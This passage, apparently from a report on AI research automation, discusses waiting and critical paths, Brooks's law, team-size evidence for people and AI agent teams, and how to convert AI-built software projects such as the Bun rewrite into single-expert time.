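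In the example project, the team's own steps on the critical path take 18 weeks, and the experiment and the approval take another eight. A team ten times faster would finish its own steps in 1.8 weeks, so the project would take about ten weeks. This estimate counts the eight weeks of data collection as work. If the team mostly spends them waiting for people to return a survey, data collection still takes eight weeks and the project takes 17. Predicting the gain requires knowing what people were doing during each step, which a project plan rarely shows.

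### When the wait is a training run

The formula is hard to apply to AI research. Researchers wait for training runs, and working faster doesn't speed up the chips. But they can choose which runs to do, so the amount of waiting isn't fixed.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask how much faster companies would improve their AI algorithms if AI systems did all the research. They imagine three companies that have the same total amount of computing but very different amounts of labour:

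| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

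AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. In one calendar year, each does as much work as a person does in 50 years, while the company's chips do only one year's computing. About a factor of three of this speed comes from working day and night.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, because a week leaves so little time to think. To be consistent, they should also expect AutomatedCorp to achieve far more than NormalCorp, unless the amount of labour companies have today is somehow special. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of a year. From this he infers that AutomatedCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

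These guesses imply very little waiting. By the formula, a worker who is 50 times faster finishes 20 times sooner only if waiting made up about 3% of the original calendar time. For a tenfold gain, it could be about 8%. AutomatedCorp also has more and better researchers, so the comparison is loose. But if AI researchers spend close to two-thirds of a project waiting, as in the 480-hour example, Greenblatt's estimate can only be right if the waiting shrinks too. It could shrink, because researchers with 50 times as long to think between runs might design smaller experiments, stop bad ones sooner, and skip those whose results they could predict.

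Several commenters on *Slow corporations* doubt that researchers could shrink their experiments enough. Greenblatt had argued that computing is unlikely to be a hard limit, because the amount used in machine-learning research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years and research kept working throughout. One commenter answered that the scarce experiments are those close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew along with the computing, so the number of such experiments a company could run didn't rise much. In this view, researchers may learn only a tenth as much from an experiment a tenth of the size, and more thinking can't make up the difference.

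One reply defended the post by arguing that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. It might give up a factor of about 1,000 in training computation, equivalent to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, and could then run many experiments near its chosen size. Another commenter pointed out that many ideas help small models but fail in large ones, and guessed, without first-hand evidence, that developers test new methods within a factor of 100 of the final size. Some methods carry over, since companies still use techniques that researchers developed on much smaller models.

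The objection to SlowCorp itself seems stronger to a reader interested in waiting. Large training runs normally take longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one, however many chips it had. It would also have 625,000 chips per researcher but lack the tools to use them well. Some of its failure would therefore come from waits and habits unrelated to a shortage of labour, and that part is not evidence of what more labour would do for NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore such difficulties. One commenter tried and couldn't, which is a problem for an argument that relies on intuition.

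Another commenter on *Slow corporations* describes the dispute in terms of the network of steps that leads to a discovery. Faster workers gain little if the network is deep and narrow, because most steps have to wait for an earlier one, but they gain a lot if it is wide and offers ways around each slow step. The commenter says people mostly answer this critical path question by intuition. Records of how long researchers wait for runs, and of how often they could have done something else equally useful, would be better evidence.

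### Running projects side by side

An AI developer with enough computing power can start a separate copy of a system for each project. No copy then has to divide its time between projects, so the delays in Coviello and colleagues' model disappear. A single copy could also switch to another project whenever it has to wait, as the developers in the 1990s diaries did.

This increases output, but it doesn't speed up a project that is waiting for its own experiment. In the 336-hour project, the AI system works for 16 hours and waits for 320. With 21 such projects open and perfectly scheduled, it would always be working, because 21 × 16 = 336. It would finish a project every 16 hours on average, but each project would still take 336 hours. If all 21 needed the same reviewer or the same chips, queues would make each one take longer. The company that He and colleagues studied had a milder form of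 this problem. Active developers opened about twice as many pull requests as before, while AI-written requests took longer to get through than others.

| Cause of the wait | Does a faster worker shorten it? | Can working side by side avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The worker is busy with other projects | Yes | Yes, with a copy for each project |
| Independent experiments run one after another | No | Yes, with enough machines |
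| Each experiment depends on the last result | No | No |
| Work is in a queue for a reviewer | No, and more output can lengthen it | Only with more reviewers or less review |
| A colleague hasn't replied | No | Only if another person or system knows the answer |
| A physical process has to run its course | No | No |

The time a project spends waiting for experiments depends on how many can run at once. Suppose the 320 hours of waiting consist of ten runs of 32 hours each. If no run depends on another's result, a team with ten machines can start them all at once and wait only 32 hours. With a tenfold faster worker, the project then takes 16 + 32 = 48 hours instead of 480, a tenfold reduction in calendar time. If the team needs the first five results to design the other five runs, the waiting takes 64 hours and the project 80. If each run depends on the one before, the waiting stays at 320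 hours no matter how many machines or copies the team has.

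## Brooks's law and the effect of team size

People who share a project have to learn it, divide it up and keep each other informed, which takes hours that one person working alone would not spend. The number of person-months in a project therefore depends partly on how many people worked on it and when they joined. By contrast, ten machines can run ten independent experiments in parallel without anyone having to tell one machine what the others are doing.

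The best-known account of these costs is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. *Brooks's law* is his claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and his argument for it is more careful than the slogan.

### Three costs of adding people

Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to communicate. Picking cotton comes close, since twice as many pickers clear a field in about half the time. Other tasks can't be divided at all. Brooks gave the example of pregnancy, which takes nine months and can't be shared among several women. Most software work lies in between, because different people can write the parts but the parts have to fit together.

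Newcomers first need training in the project's technology, aims and plan. Someone who already knows the project has to train them, and each newcomer adds roughly the same amount of training work. The team also has to divide the work again. If three people have split a job three ways and two more join, some finished work may no longer fit the new division, and testing the parts together takes longer.

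The third cost is communication, and it can grow much faster than the team. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 10 pairs for five people and 45 for ten. Suppose each pair takes four hours a month from both of its members, or about an hour a week:

| Team size | Pairs | Coordination per person (hours a month) | Time left for the work, whole team (hours a month) |
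|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 167 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 755 |
| 10 | 45 | 36 | 1,310 |
| 21 | 210 | 80 | 1,827 |
| 30 | 435 | 116 | 1,530 |

Doubling a team from five people to ten adds only 74% to the total working time. The total peaks at 21 people, because each further member takes more time from the others than they contribute. This peak depends heavily on the assumed four hours a month. It would be 11 people at eight hours a month and 42 at two.

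Teams rarely have everyone talk to everyone. If each person deals only with their manager and direct reports, 20 people have 19 links instead of 190. Brooks recommended a stricter arrangement, the *surgical team*, which he took from the computer scientist Harlan Mills. One chief programmer writes the critical parts, and the others support that person with tools, tests and documentation.

Brooks also recognized that a large team can waste many person-months and still be the only way to finish a project in time. He estimated that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. He then imagined a team of ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as an ordinary one, who gained another factor of seven because a small team communicates less. They would need 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, and by then the product might be obsolete.

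### A late project

Brooks's main example is a task that a manager estimates at 12 person-months and gives to three people for four months. The team is scheduled to reach a milestone at the end of each month, but takes two months to reach the first. If the manager believes that only the first part was underestimated, they will calculate that 9 person-months of work remain. Finishing on time, in the two months left, would require 4.5 people, so the manager adds two.

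One of the original three then spends the third month training the newcomers. The other two complete 2 person-months of work, which leaves 7 person-months for five people to do in one month. The team will miss the deadline even without counting the time needed to divide the work again and do extra testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

That conclusion depends on how much work the new division and the testing add. Without the newcomers, the original three people would need another 9/3 = 3 months. With them, and if training is the only extra work, the project needs 1 + 7/5 = 2.4 months, which is still late but sooner than without help. The newcomers would make no difference if the new division and the testing added 3 person-months, a quarter of the original estimate.

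The amount of work left matters at least as much. The table repeats the calculation for projects at different stages, with finishing times in months from the day the two people join:

| Work left (person-months) | Three people carry on | Five people, training is the only cost | Five people, 1.5 person-months also lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
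| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Training takes a month in every row, but newcomers who join near the end of a project have little time left to make up for that month. Late projects are often close to their planned end, so Brooks's law fits them better than it fits projects in general.

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick came to a similar view in *Software Project Dynamics* (1991), using a computer simulation of a software project. In the simulation, adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always make it later. Brooks discussed their work in the 1995 edition of his book. He also described a model by Richard Stutzke, who had checked it against a real project that fell behind, doubled its staff and still met its original schedule. Brooks kept the law as a rule of thumb to warn against instinctively adding people to a late project.

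Suppose five more people join the five-person example project at the start of its seven-week analysis. Assume that the analysis divides perfectly and that three of the original members spend three weeks training the newcomers. In that time, the other two do 6 of the 35 person-weeks of work. All ten people then finish the remaining 29 in 2.9 weeks, so the analysis takes 5.9 weeks. This shortens the project by about 4%, from 26 weeks to about 25, but increases the labour by about 18%, or 24 person-weeks (about five and a half person-months).

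### Models that turn labour into a schedule

Cost estimators need a figure for how long a given amount of labour will take. The basic version of Boehm's COCOMO model uses

months = 2.5 × (person-months)^0.38

For 100 person-months, the formula gives 2.5 × 5.75, or about 14 months, with an average staff of seven. For 200 person-months, it gives about 19 months and 11 people. Doubling the labour makes the schedule 30% longer and the team 54% larger, so larger projects usually get both more people and more time.

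The formula describes the usual schedule for a project of a given size. It doesn't predict what happens if a manager staffs the same project more heavily. The example project takes 33 person-months by COCOMO's count. For a project of that size, the formula gives 9.4 months with three or four people, but the team takes six months with five. This is weak evidence that the team is rushing, because writing software is only one of the project's seven steps.

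In Lawrence Putnam's 1978 model, the labour needed for a program of a given size, built by an organisation of given productivity, is proportional to 1/(schedule)^4. Cutting the schedule by 20% multiplies the labour by 1/0.8^4, or about 2.4, and the team size by about three. If the example project followed this rule, finishing in 4.8 months instead of six would take 73 person-months and a team of about 15.

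Putnam's fourth-power rule can't hold over a wide range of schedules. Doubling the schedule to 12 months would cut the labour to a sixteenth, less than two person-months, which one person could do in about a sixth of their time. In COCOMO II, the later version of Boehm's model, shortening the schedule adds much less labour. A schedule 25% shorter than usual raises the labour by 43%, whereas Putnam's rule would more than triple it.

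Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering professor writing in Communications of the ACM (2019), argues that extra people can shorten a project by at most 25% from its *nominal schedule*, the one that cost estimation identifies as best. He takes this limit from a 2006 book by Steve McConnell, who plotted curves from several published studies and cost models. The curves show different costs for shortening the schedule, but none goes below 75% of the nominal schedule.

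Meyer presents the limit as a replacement for Brooks's law, which he considers a description of bad management. He argues that a competent manager can use additional people to save time, and that Brooks was only writing about projects that were already late. The law's wording does refer only to late projects, but Meyer's limit supports Brooks's underlying point that adding labour saves less and less time.

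If the limit applies only to the team's own steps, the example project could not save a full quarter of its time, because its experiment and approval take eight weeks however many people it employs. Shortening the other 18 weeks on the critical path by 25% gives 13.5 + 8 = 21.5 weeks, a saving of 17%.

In some of McConnell's curves, total labour falls when a smaller team takes longer than the nominal schedule, and in others it rises. Anyone who restates a team's project as one expert's time has to extrapolate towards smaller teams and longer schedules.

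Derek Jones, who writes The Shape of Code, doubts the basis of such models. He says they reflect how people thought large American defence and space projects of the 1960s and 1970s worked. They treat each project as self-contained, with interchangeable people available whenever it needs them. He adds that the models fitted the little data available about as well as several other models did, and that some "hand waving" can make Putnam's look good. The projects in the CESAW dataset, including the stop-and-start project 614, needed between three person-months and three person-years of work. Jones suspects that most software projects fall in that range.

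His objection weakens the 25% limit too. The fact that several curves stop at the same point is less convincing if they are based on similar projects, and COCOMO II's most compressed schedule setting is exactly 75%. The limit is a reasonable warning for a large software project with a conventional schedule. It is much less reliable for a research project, or for a team whose employer kept it too small from the start.

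### Experiments with people

In *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (2007), Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues tested the smallest possible increase in team size, from one person to two. They hired 295 professional Java consultants for a day. Ninety-nine worked alone, and the rest worked in 98 pairs, each sharing one computer. Each individual or pair made changes to one of two software systems, which differed in complexity.

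Pairs finished 8% sooner on average and produced 7% more correct solutions, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because two people each worked 92% as long as one person working alone, labour rose by 84%. On the simpler system, pairs were 20% faster but did not produce more correct solutions. On the complex one, they produced 48% more correct solutions but saved no significant time.

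Adding a second person often improved the work rather than making it faster, so the extra time would look wasted if we compared only hours. But pairs don't divide a job into parts, so this experiment can't show what happens when team members split up the work.

For *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), Mao, Mason and colleagues recruited people online into 47 teams of one to 32 members. The teams read Twitter messages about a typhoon and placed reports of damage on a shared map, as volunteers do after real disasters.

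Mao and colleagues found that team members put in less effort than people working independently and shifted towards easier and less productive parts of the job. This loss of effort is separate from the three kinds of extra work Brooks described. But people also collaborated more as teams grew, and the largest teams did better than an equal number of independent workers. The researchers concluded that the gains from collaboration outweighed the lost effort.

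Mapping suits a large team because people can place reports without waiting for others to finish theirs, and newcomers can learn the job quickly. The result is evidence against any general rule that larger teams waste labour, but it provides little evidence about work in which one person's mistake stops everyone else.

### The dispute over open-source projects

Records of open-source software let researchers study far larger teams than they could hire. These records are mainly *commits*, saved sets of changes to a program. Two groups used them and reached opposite conclusions.

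Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that output grew faster than the number of active developers, c. They described output as proportional to c^β, with a typical β of about 4/3. At that value, doubling a team would multiply its output by about 2.5. They proposed that one person's contribution sets off contributions from others.

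Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) disputed this in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, which covered 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits. Output per developer fell as teams grew. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that individual productivity declines as a group gets larger. Scholtes and colleagues linked the size of the decline to how quickly the network of developers editing each other's code grew.

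In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how similar data could support both views. Three of the four had also written the 2016 study, so they were not neutral in the dispute. They started with over 125 million repositories on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, but only 1.4% were original collaborative projects with enough activity to study.

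Most of those projects had very small teams. Among the projects still active, 95,763 had two to four members and only 28 had more than 871. A random sample would have contained almost no large teams, so Gote and colleagues sampled separately from ten size ranges, for a total of 201 projects. They measured output per member over 42-week periods in eight ways, including the number of commits and the complexity of the changed code.

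Output per member fell with team size on all eight measures. The regression coefficients imply a drop of 13% to 21% each time a team doubles. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, the drop was 22% to 30%.

The second comparison suggests how a positive result could arise by mistake. Developers who edited code by many different colleagues tended to be more productive, and larger teams had more such developers. In an invented example, members of teams of two and four edit the code of few colleagues and produce 10 and 8 units each, while members of teams of eight and 16 edit the code of many and produce 14 and 11. Within each group the larger team produces less per person, yet a line fitted through all four points slopes upwards. Gote and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in studies dominated by small teams, but they didn't show that it accounts for any particular earlier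 result.

*Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analysis with four tools for extracting data from software records. The negative relation appeared with all four, and the correlation between team size and commits varied by at most 0.04. An error in one tool is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but any problem with how the study defines a team would affect all four analyses.

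Gote and colleagues count everyone who changed any code within 42 weeks as a team member, which is a serious weakness. If 20 strangers each contribute one small correction to a project with five full-time developers, the team grows from five to 25 and average output per member falls by almost 80%, although nobody has slowed down. Part of the measured decline may therefore come from occasional contributors rather than from the extra work of coordination.

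Even taken at face value, the decline doesn't confirm Brooks's law. If a team doubles in size and each member produces 22% to 30% less, the team still produces 40% to 56% more. It uses more labour per unit of output but finishes sooner. For the law to hold, the additional people would have to reduce the total progress the team makes by the deadline, and average output over 42 weeks can't show whether they do.

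### When more people help

None of these studies added people to late projects, so the evidence for the strict form of the law comes mostly from Brooks's experience and the models built on it. The models suggest that the law holds when training takes a large share of the time left and when newcomers have to work on parts that depend on everyone else's. It fails when people join early, already know the project, or can take over a separate piece of work.

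One project can contain both kinds of work. In the example project, more interviewers could probably speed up the eight-week data collection after a day's training. This would shorten the project by at most two weeks, because writing the software would then become the longer path. Adding people to the three-week design stage would more likely slow it down, because everyone has to agree on a single design. A newcomer who takes over the documentation would do little harm but would not make the project finish sooner.

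### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can give the same job to AI agent teams of different sizes hundreds of times, which would be far too expensive with people. The agents in a team are usually copies of one model, so differences in skill don't distort the comparison.

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports on 1,902 runs in which up to 16 Claude agents worked on small programming jobs. In one kind of job, each agent held part of a specification that the team had to piece together. Teams sent an average of 6.1 messages per run with two agents, 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. In the other kind, each agent was responsible for some steps in a chain of calculations, and the number of messages grew roughly as the team size to the power of 1.92, which is close to the square.

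Much of this growth came from first contacts early in the run. On a 16-step chain the growth stopped, with an average of 47.0 messages among eight agents and 46.8 among 16. The larger teams had switched to broadcasts, which go to everyone at once, and Destefanis and Aste conclude that the extra messaging from adding agents falls to zero. Their count treats a broadcast as one message, though among 16 agents it has 15 recipients. If each recipient is counted separately, their averages imply about 121 deliveries per run with eight agents and 522 with 16, so the larger team had over four times as many messages to read in total.

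In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small organisation in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If each link between two agents took 12% of each one's time, coordination would take 96% of working time if all nine agents talked to each other, and about 21% on average in a reporting tree. The agents' organisation was therefore much closer to a tree, with some additional contact between specialists.

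As training went on, the agents also moved towards something like Brooks's surgical team. The share of plans that split a program into components fell from 71% to 36%, while the share built around one main author, with others testing and reviewing, rose from 22% to 49%. Coordination made up 6.5% of the lead engineer's actions, compared with 31% for the other specialists. Nobody had prescribed this arrangement, although the model's training text may have included descriptions of it.

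Dividing the work can cause failures that more communication doesn't fix. Destefanis and Aste had teams of agents write an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine of ten runs, while teams of eight failed all ten. The failure always occurred between steps seven and eight, where the agents had to decide whether to round at each step or once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent was responsible for both steps. In the teams of eight, two agents each knew half of the rule, and although the teams discussed rounding in every run, they never resolved it.

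*CooperBench* (2026) reports similar trouble with software features. Two agents that each added one feature to the same program did worse than one agent that added both. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also added a feature, part of the fall would come from having more features to get right. If two independent features both work 68.6% of the time, each works about 83% of the time. At that rate, three features would all work 57% of the time, and four would all work 47% of the time. The measured rates are well below these.

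Other kinds of work gain from a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same amount of computing for each. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

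Kim and colleagues held computing constant, so their teams had no more total labour than the single agent. They tested whether dividing a fixed amount of labour among more workers helps. An employer who hires more people is also paying for more labour, so a team could do worse than a single agent in this comparison and still finish a real project sooner.

Zarov and colleagues let the labour grow with the team and found diminishing returns much like those in open-source software. The table shows how much code a team produces when it doubles in size. The open-source figures are the ones that Gote and colleagues' results imply:

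| Teams | Output when the team doubles |
|---|---|
| Open-source projects, by size alone | 1.58 to 1.74 times |
| Open-source projects with similar patterns of collaboration | 1.40 to 1.56 times |
| AI agents on open-ended tasks | 1.58 times |
| AI agents on tasks with a fixed answer or specification | 1.24 times |

The AI figures probably exaggerate the decline, because they are based on the number of specialists and leave out the CEO. Zarov and colleagues calculate that if output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team, their method would still show it growing as the number of specialists to the power 0.73, so that doubling the specialists would multiply output by 1.66. On open-ended tasks, most of the apparent loss could therefore come from leaving the CEO out of the count.

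The best team size can depend on the measure used to choose it. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 agents build eight web applications. They placed the optimum at about eight agents, the size at which each agent used the fewest *tokens*, the units of text that a model reads and writes. But for a fixed job, a low average per agent may only mean that more agents shared the work. The team's total token use rose with every increase in size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall.

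On open-ended research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, Zarov and colleagues found that organisations with two and four specialists finished slightly ahead of a single agent, while those with eight finished slightly behind. All four scores lay between 0.181 and 0.198, so the differences are too small to establish an optimum. Zarov and colleagues also cite tests by Anthropic in which teams of Claude Opus 5.5 worked on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size from one agent to 100, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The best size evidently depends on the model, the task and the time available.

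Of the extra work that comes with adding team members, training newcomers differs most between AI models and humans. A new copy of a model has the same skills as the others and can read the project's files and its teammates' records straight away. In Zarov and colleagues' tests, organisations first had to hire and plan, and those with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours.

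In Brooks's example, counting only the time lost to training, adding two newcomers shortens the project if more than 4.5 person-months of work remain. This threshold is proportional to the training time. If training took a day instead of a month, the threshold would be 4.5 person-days, so newcomers could help an AI team until very near the end of a project. This remains a prediction, because the experiments compared teams of different sizes and did not test adding people to late projects. It also assumes that the remaining work can be divided, which the invoice calculation shows is not always true.

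AI teams can also save time without saving labour. When Zarov and colleagues gave a single agent as many output tokens as a team of agents used, it recovered about four-fifths of the team's advantage in score but took about three times as long. They calculated the running times from the work each agent did. For the same number of tokens, the team's main benefit was that it finished sooner.

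## Restating a team's project as one expert's time

To compare a team's project with METR's time horizons, an evaluator has to estimate the project's *single-expert equivalent*, the number of focused work-hours one competent person would need to do it alone. This usually differs from the team's total hours, because a lone expert has no colleagues to train or keep informed but has to learn whatever those colleagues knew.

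### The conversion

The estimate can be written as

single-expert hours = F × (1 − d) × (1 + s)

F is the team's focused hours, d is the share of those hours spent on training, coordination and duplicated work, and s is the extra time, also expressed as a share, that one person needs because they lack some of the team's specialities.

For the example project, F is about 3,000 hours, assuming that 60% of the 5,010 paid hours were focused. The ranges for d (10% to 20%) and s (10% to 60%) are also assumptions. Removing d leaves 2,400 to 2,700 hours. Adding s then gives a range from 2,640 hours (2,400 plus 10%) to 4,320 hours (2,700 plus 60%). At 100 focused hours a month, which is 60% of 167 paid hours, one expert would need 26 to 43 months to do what the team finished in six.

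The range for d is plausible for a team of five. If each pair spends four hours a month coordinating, as in the earlier illustration, the team uses 480 hours in six months, or 16% of the total. Dividing up the work also takes time. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) guesses that it might take two months to split a six-month project precisely enough for people to carry it out without understanding the whole. This would take one team member about 200 focused hours, or 7% of the team's total. Records of open-source projects suggest a higher d. If output per member falls by 13% to 21% each time a team doubles in size, a team of five would lose 28% to 42% of its output, although those records count occasional contributors as team members.

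The range for s is wide because s depends on who the expert is. Suppose the expert has one of the team's five specialities. At the low end, they have 240 extra hours for the other four, or 60 per speciality, which is enough for a short course. At the high end, they have 1,620 hours, or about 400 per speciality, which is four months of focused work.

There is little evidence for choosing a value of s. The gap that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers was on short tasks in unfamiliar code, so we can't use it to estimate how long a programmer needs to learn statistics. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that people mostly do tasks they specialise in, so they take less time than an experienced engineer would on average. A lone expert loses this advantage on most of the project, so s has to cover slower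 work as well as learning.

### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at 60% focused time, d = 15% and s = 35%. With all three at those values, the expert needs about 3,440 hours, or 34 months.

| Assumption | Range | Single-expert hours | Months for one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of paid hours that is focused | 40% to 80% | 2,295 to 4,590 | 34 in both cases |
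| Training, coordination and duplicated work (d) | 20% to 10% | 3,240 to 3,645 | 32 to 36 |
| Missing specialities (s) | 10% to 60% | 2,805 to 4,080 | 28 to 41 |

The focused share matters most for the hours, and it doesn't affect the months if the expert is as focused as the team was. A lower share means less work in the project but also less work done each month, so the two effects cancel out. The expert then needs the team's 30 person-months × (1 − d) × (1 + s). Watts Humphrey's highest figure implies about 1,500 focused hours, which would make the single-expert equivalent 1,320 to 2,160 hours. At 50 focused hours a month, the expert would still need 26 to 43 months.

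An evaluator needs the hours to compare the project with a time horizon, so a record of what the team did all day would help most. Knowing which specialities one person lacks is more useful for planning how long that person will be busy.

### Where the conversion breaks down

The formula assumes that one person could learn everything the team knew. If a doctor has to examine patients for the data collection and a statistician has to analyse the results, either would need years of training to do the other's job. Even the highest value of s assumed here allows for less than a year and a half of study, so such a project needs two people.

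Restating a team's project as one expert's time also assumes that the work stays the same however long it takes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes what tends to happen when engineers rewrite a program by hand. They plan for nine months, but at the end of that time the original program has new features and about six months of work remain. More features are added during those six months. The rewrite takes about 18 months if the engineers are lucky and management pauses new features, and otherwise it can take more than two years.

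This problem affects a lone worker much more than a team. Suppose outside changes add one person-month of work to the 30-person-month project every month. A team of five still makes four person-months of net progress each month and finishes in 7.5 months. One person only keeps up with the changes and never finishes. If the changes add half a person-month instead, the team needs 6.7 months and the lone worker needs 60.

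Some steps need more than one person. Researchers who classify interview answers often have two people do it independently and check how well they agree. The second person's work may take only 20 hours, but a single expert who spends 20 more hours classifying the same answers again doesn't provide an independent check.

Waiting can favour either the team or the lone expert. In the example project, most of the team has no project work for much of the five-week experiment. A lone expert could spend four of those weeks on the documentation and the fifth learning the statistics for the analysis, so the experiment would hardly delay them. They would have nothing left to do during the three-week approval, and that wait brings the estimate to between 27 and 44 months. But a team member can often get an answer from the next desk, while the lone expert may wait a day for an outsider to reply. If the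 data were only available for eight weeks, the expert might not be able to collect them all, however many hours they were given in total.

### What AI systems have built

Several AI systems have now completed software projects that would take people weeks or longer. The people who ran these projects often say how long humans would have taken, and readers compare these figures with time horizons.

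The research institute Epoch AI developed the MirrorCode benchmark with METR. The AI system has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation, some example tests and a copy it can run but whose source code it can't read. It has no internet access. To pass, its version must produce exactly the original's output on every test, and Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests during the work. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best attempts passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The system worked without human help, although people had prepared the tests and the rest of the specification. Gotree is open source, so the model may have seen its code in training. Epoch AI found signs that memorisation did not dominate the benchmark's results, but couldn't rule out that it helped.

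Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a larger project at Anthropic. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working version of the Linux operating system's core on three types of processor. It relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one step on one of those processors, and the programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

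The agents wrote the compiler without anyone actively directing them, but Carlini put a lot of work into their tests and working environment. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 kept fixing the same bug and overwriting each other's changes. Carlini then wrote a new testing system that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. He doesn't say how many hours he spent on the project.

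Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. He ran up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 at a time, and after 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests. At Anthropic's public prices, this would have cost about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun, spent about three hours preparing a translation guide with Claude and then monitored the work for most of the 11 days. If he averaged ten hours a day, the translation took over 100 hours of human work.

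The 11 days don't include everything needed for a release. Sumner published his account eight weeks after merging the new code, when it was available only as a preview of the next numbered version. During those eight weeks, the team completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the translation had introduced. An estimate of human time that runs to the release would cover more work than the 11 days do.

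In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reports on two unidentified software projects that he thinks would take people three to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of which he reused for other tasks, and later reminded the AI to keep going, follow its priorities and clean up its code. He says the AI completed what looks like three to 12 months of useful work on these projects, though the code quality was low. That is between about 1% and a third of the full estimates.

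| Project | Time the AI took | Human help | Stated human time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotree (MirrorCode) | 14 hours | None during the run | 2 to 17 weeks for one engineer | Guess |
| C compiler | Two weeks | Tests and working environment, hours not stated | None | Carlini compares only costs |
| Bun | 11 days until it passed the tests | One engineer monitoring, plus three hours of preparation | About a year for three engineers | Guess by Bun's creator |
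| Greenblatt's two projects | Not stated | One to two hours of guidance, plus reminders | 3 to 30 person-years in full, 3 to 12 months for the part done | Guess |

### How good the guesses are

None of these human times comes from a timed attempt. MirrorCode's lead developer, Tom Adamczewski, calls the human times guesses and says "we don't have data on this" in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, recorded before MirrorCode's release. He calls his own estimate of several weeks for another 16,000-line program extremely speculative.

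The range for gotree at least shows how uncertain the guess is, since its upper end is 8.5 times its lower end. The comparison with the AI also depends on whether we count paid hours or calendar time. At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 paid hours, which is 6 to 49 times as long as the AI took. In calendar time, it is 24 to 204 times as long.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that an engineer would need weeks to months to rebuild MirrorCode's hardest programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the most complex tasks when the benchmark came out. The longest time estimates are therefore for programs that no AI had rebuilt at that point.

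Sumner has better grounds for his estimate than most people would, because he wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, which included translating another tool's code by hand. He also has reasons to be impressed by the result, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The experience described in The Pragmatic Engineer suggests that a year could easily be too low unless development of the old version stopped completely, as Sumner assumes it would.

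The conversion used for the example project also works for Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year, which is 36 person-months. He assumes that the engineers already know the code, so s is about zero. With d again at 10% to 20%, one of them working alone would need 29 to 32 months, or about 2,900 to 3,250 focused hours. An engineer who had never seen Bun would need longer.

### Several estimates for one program

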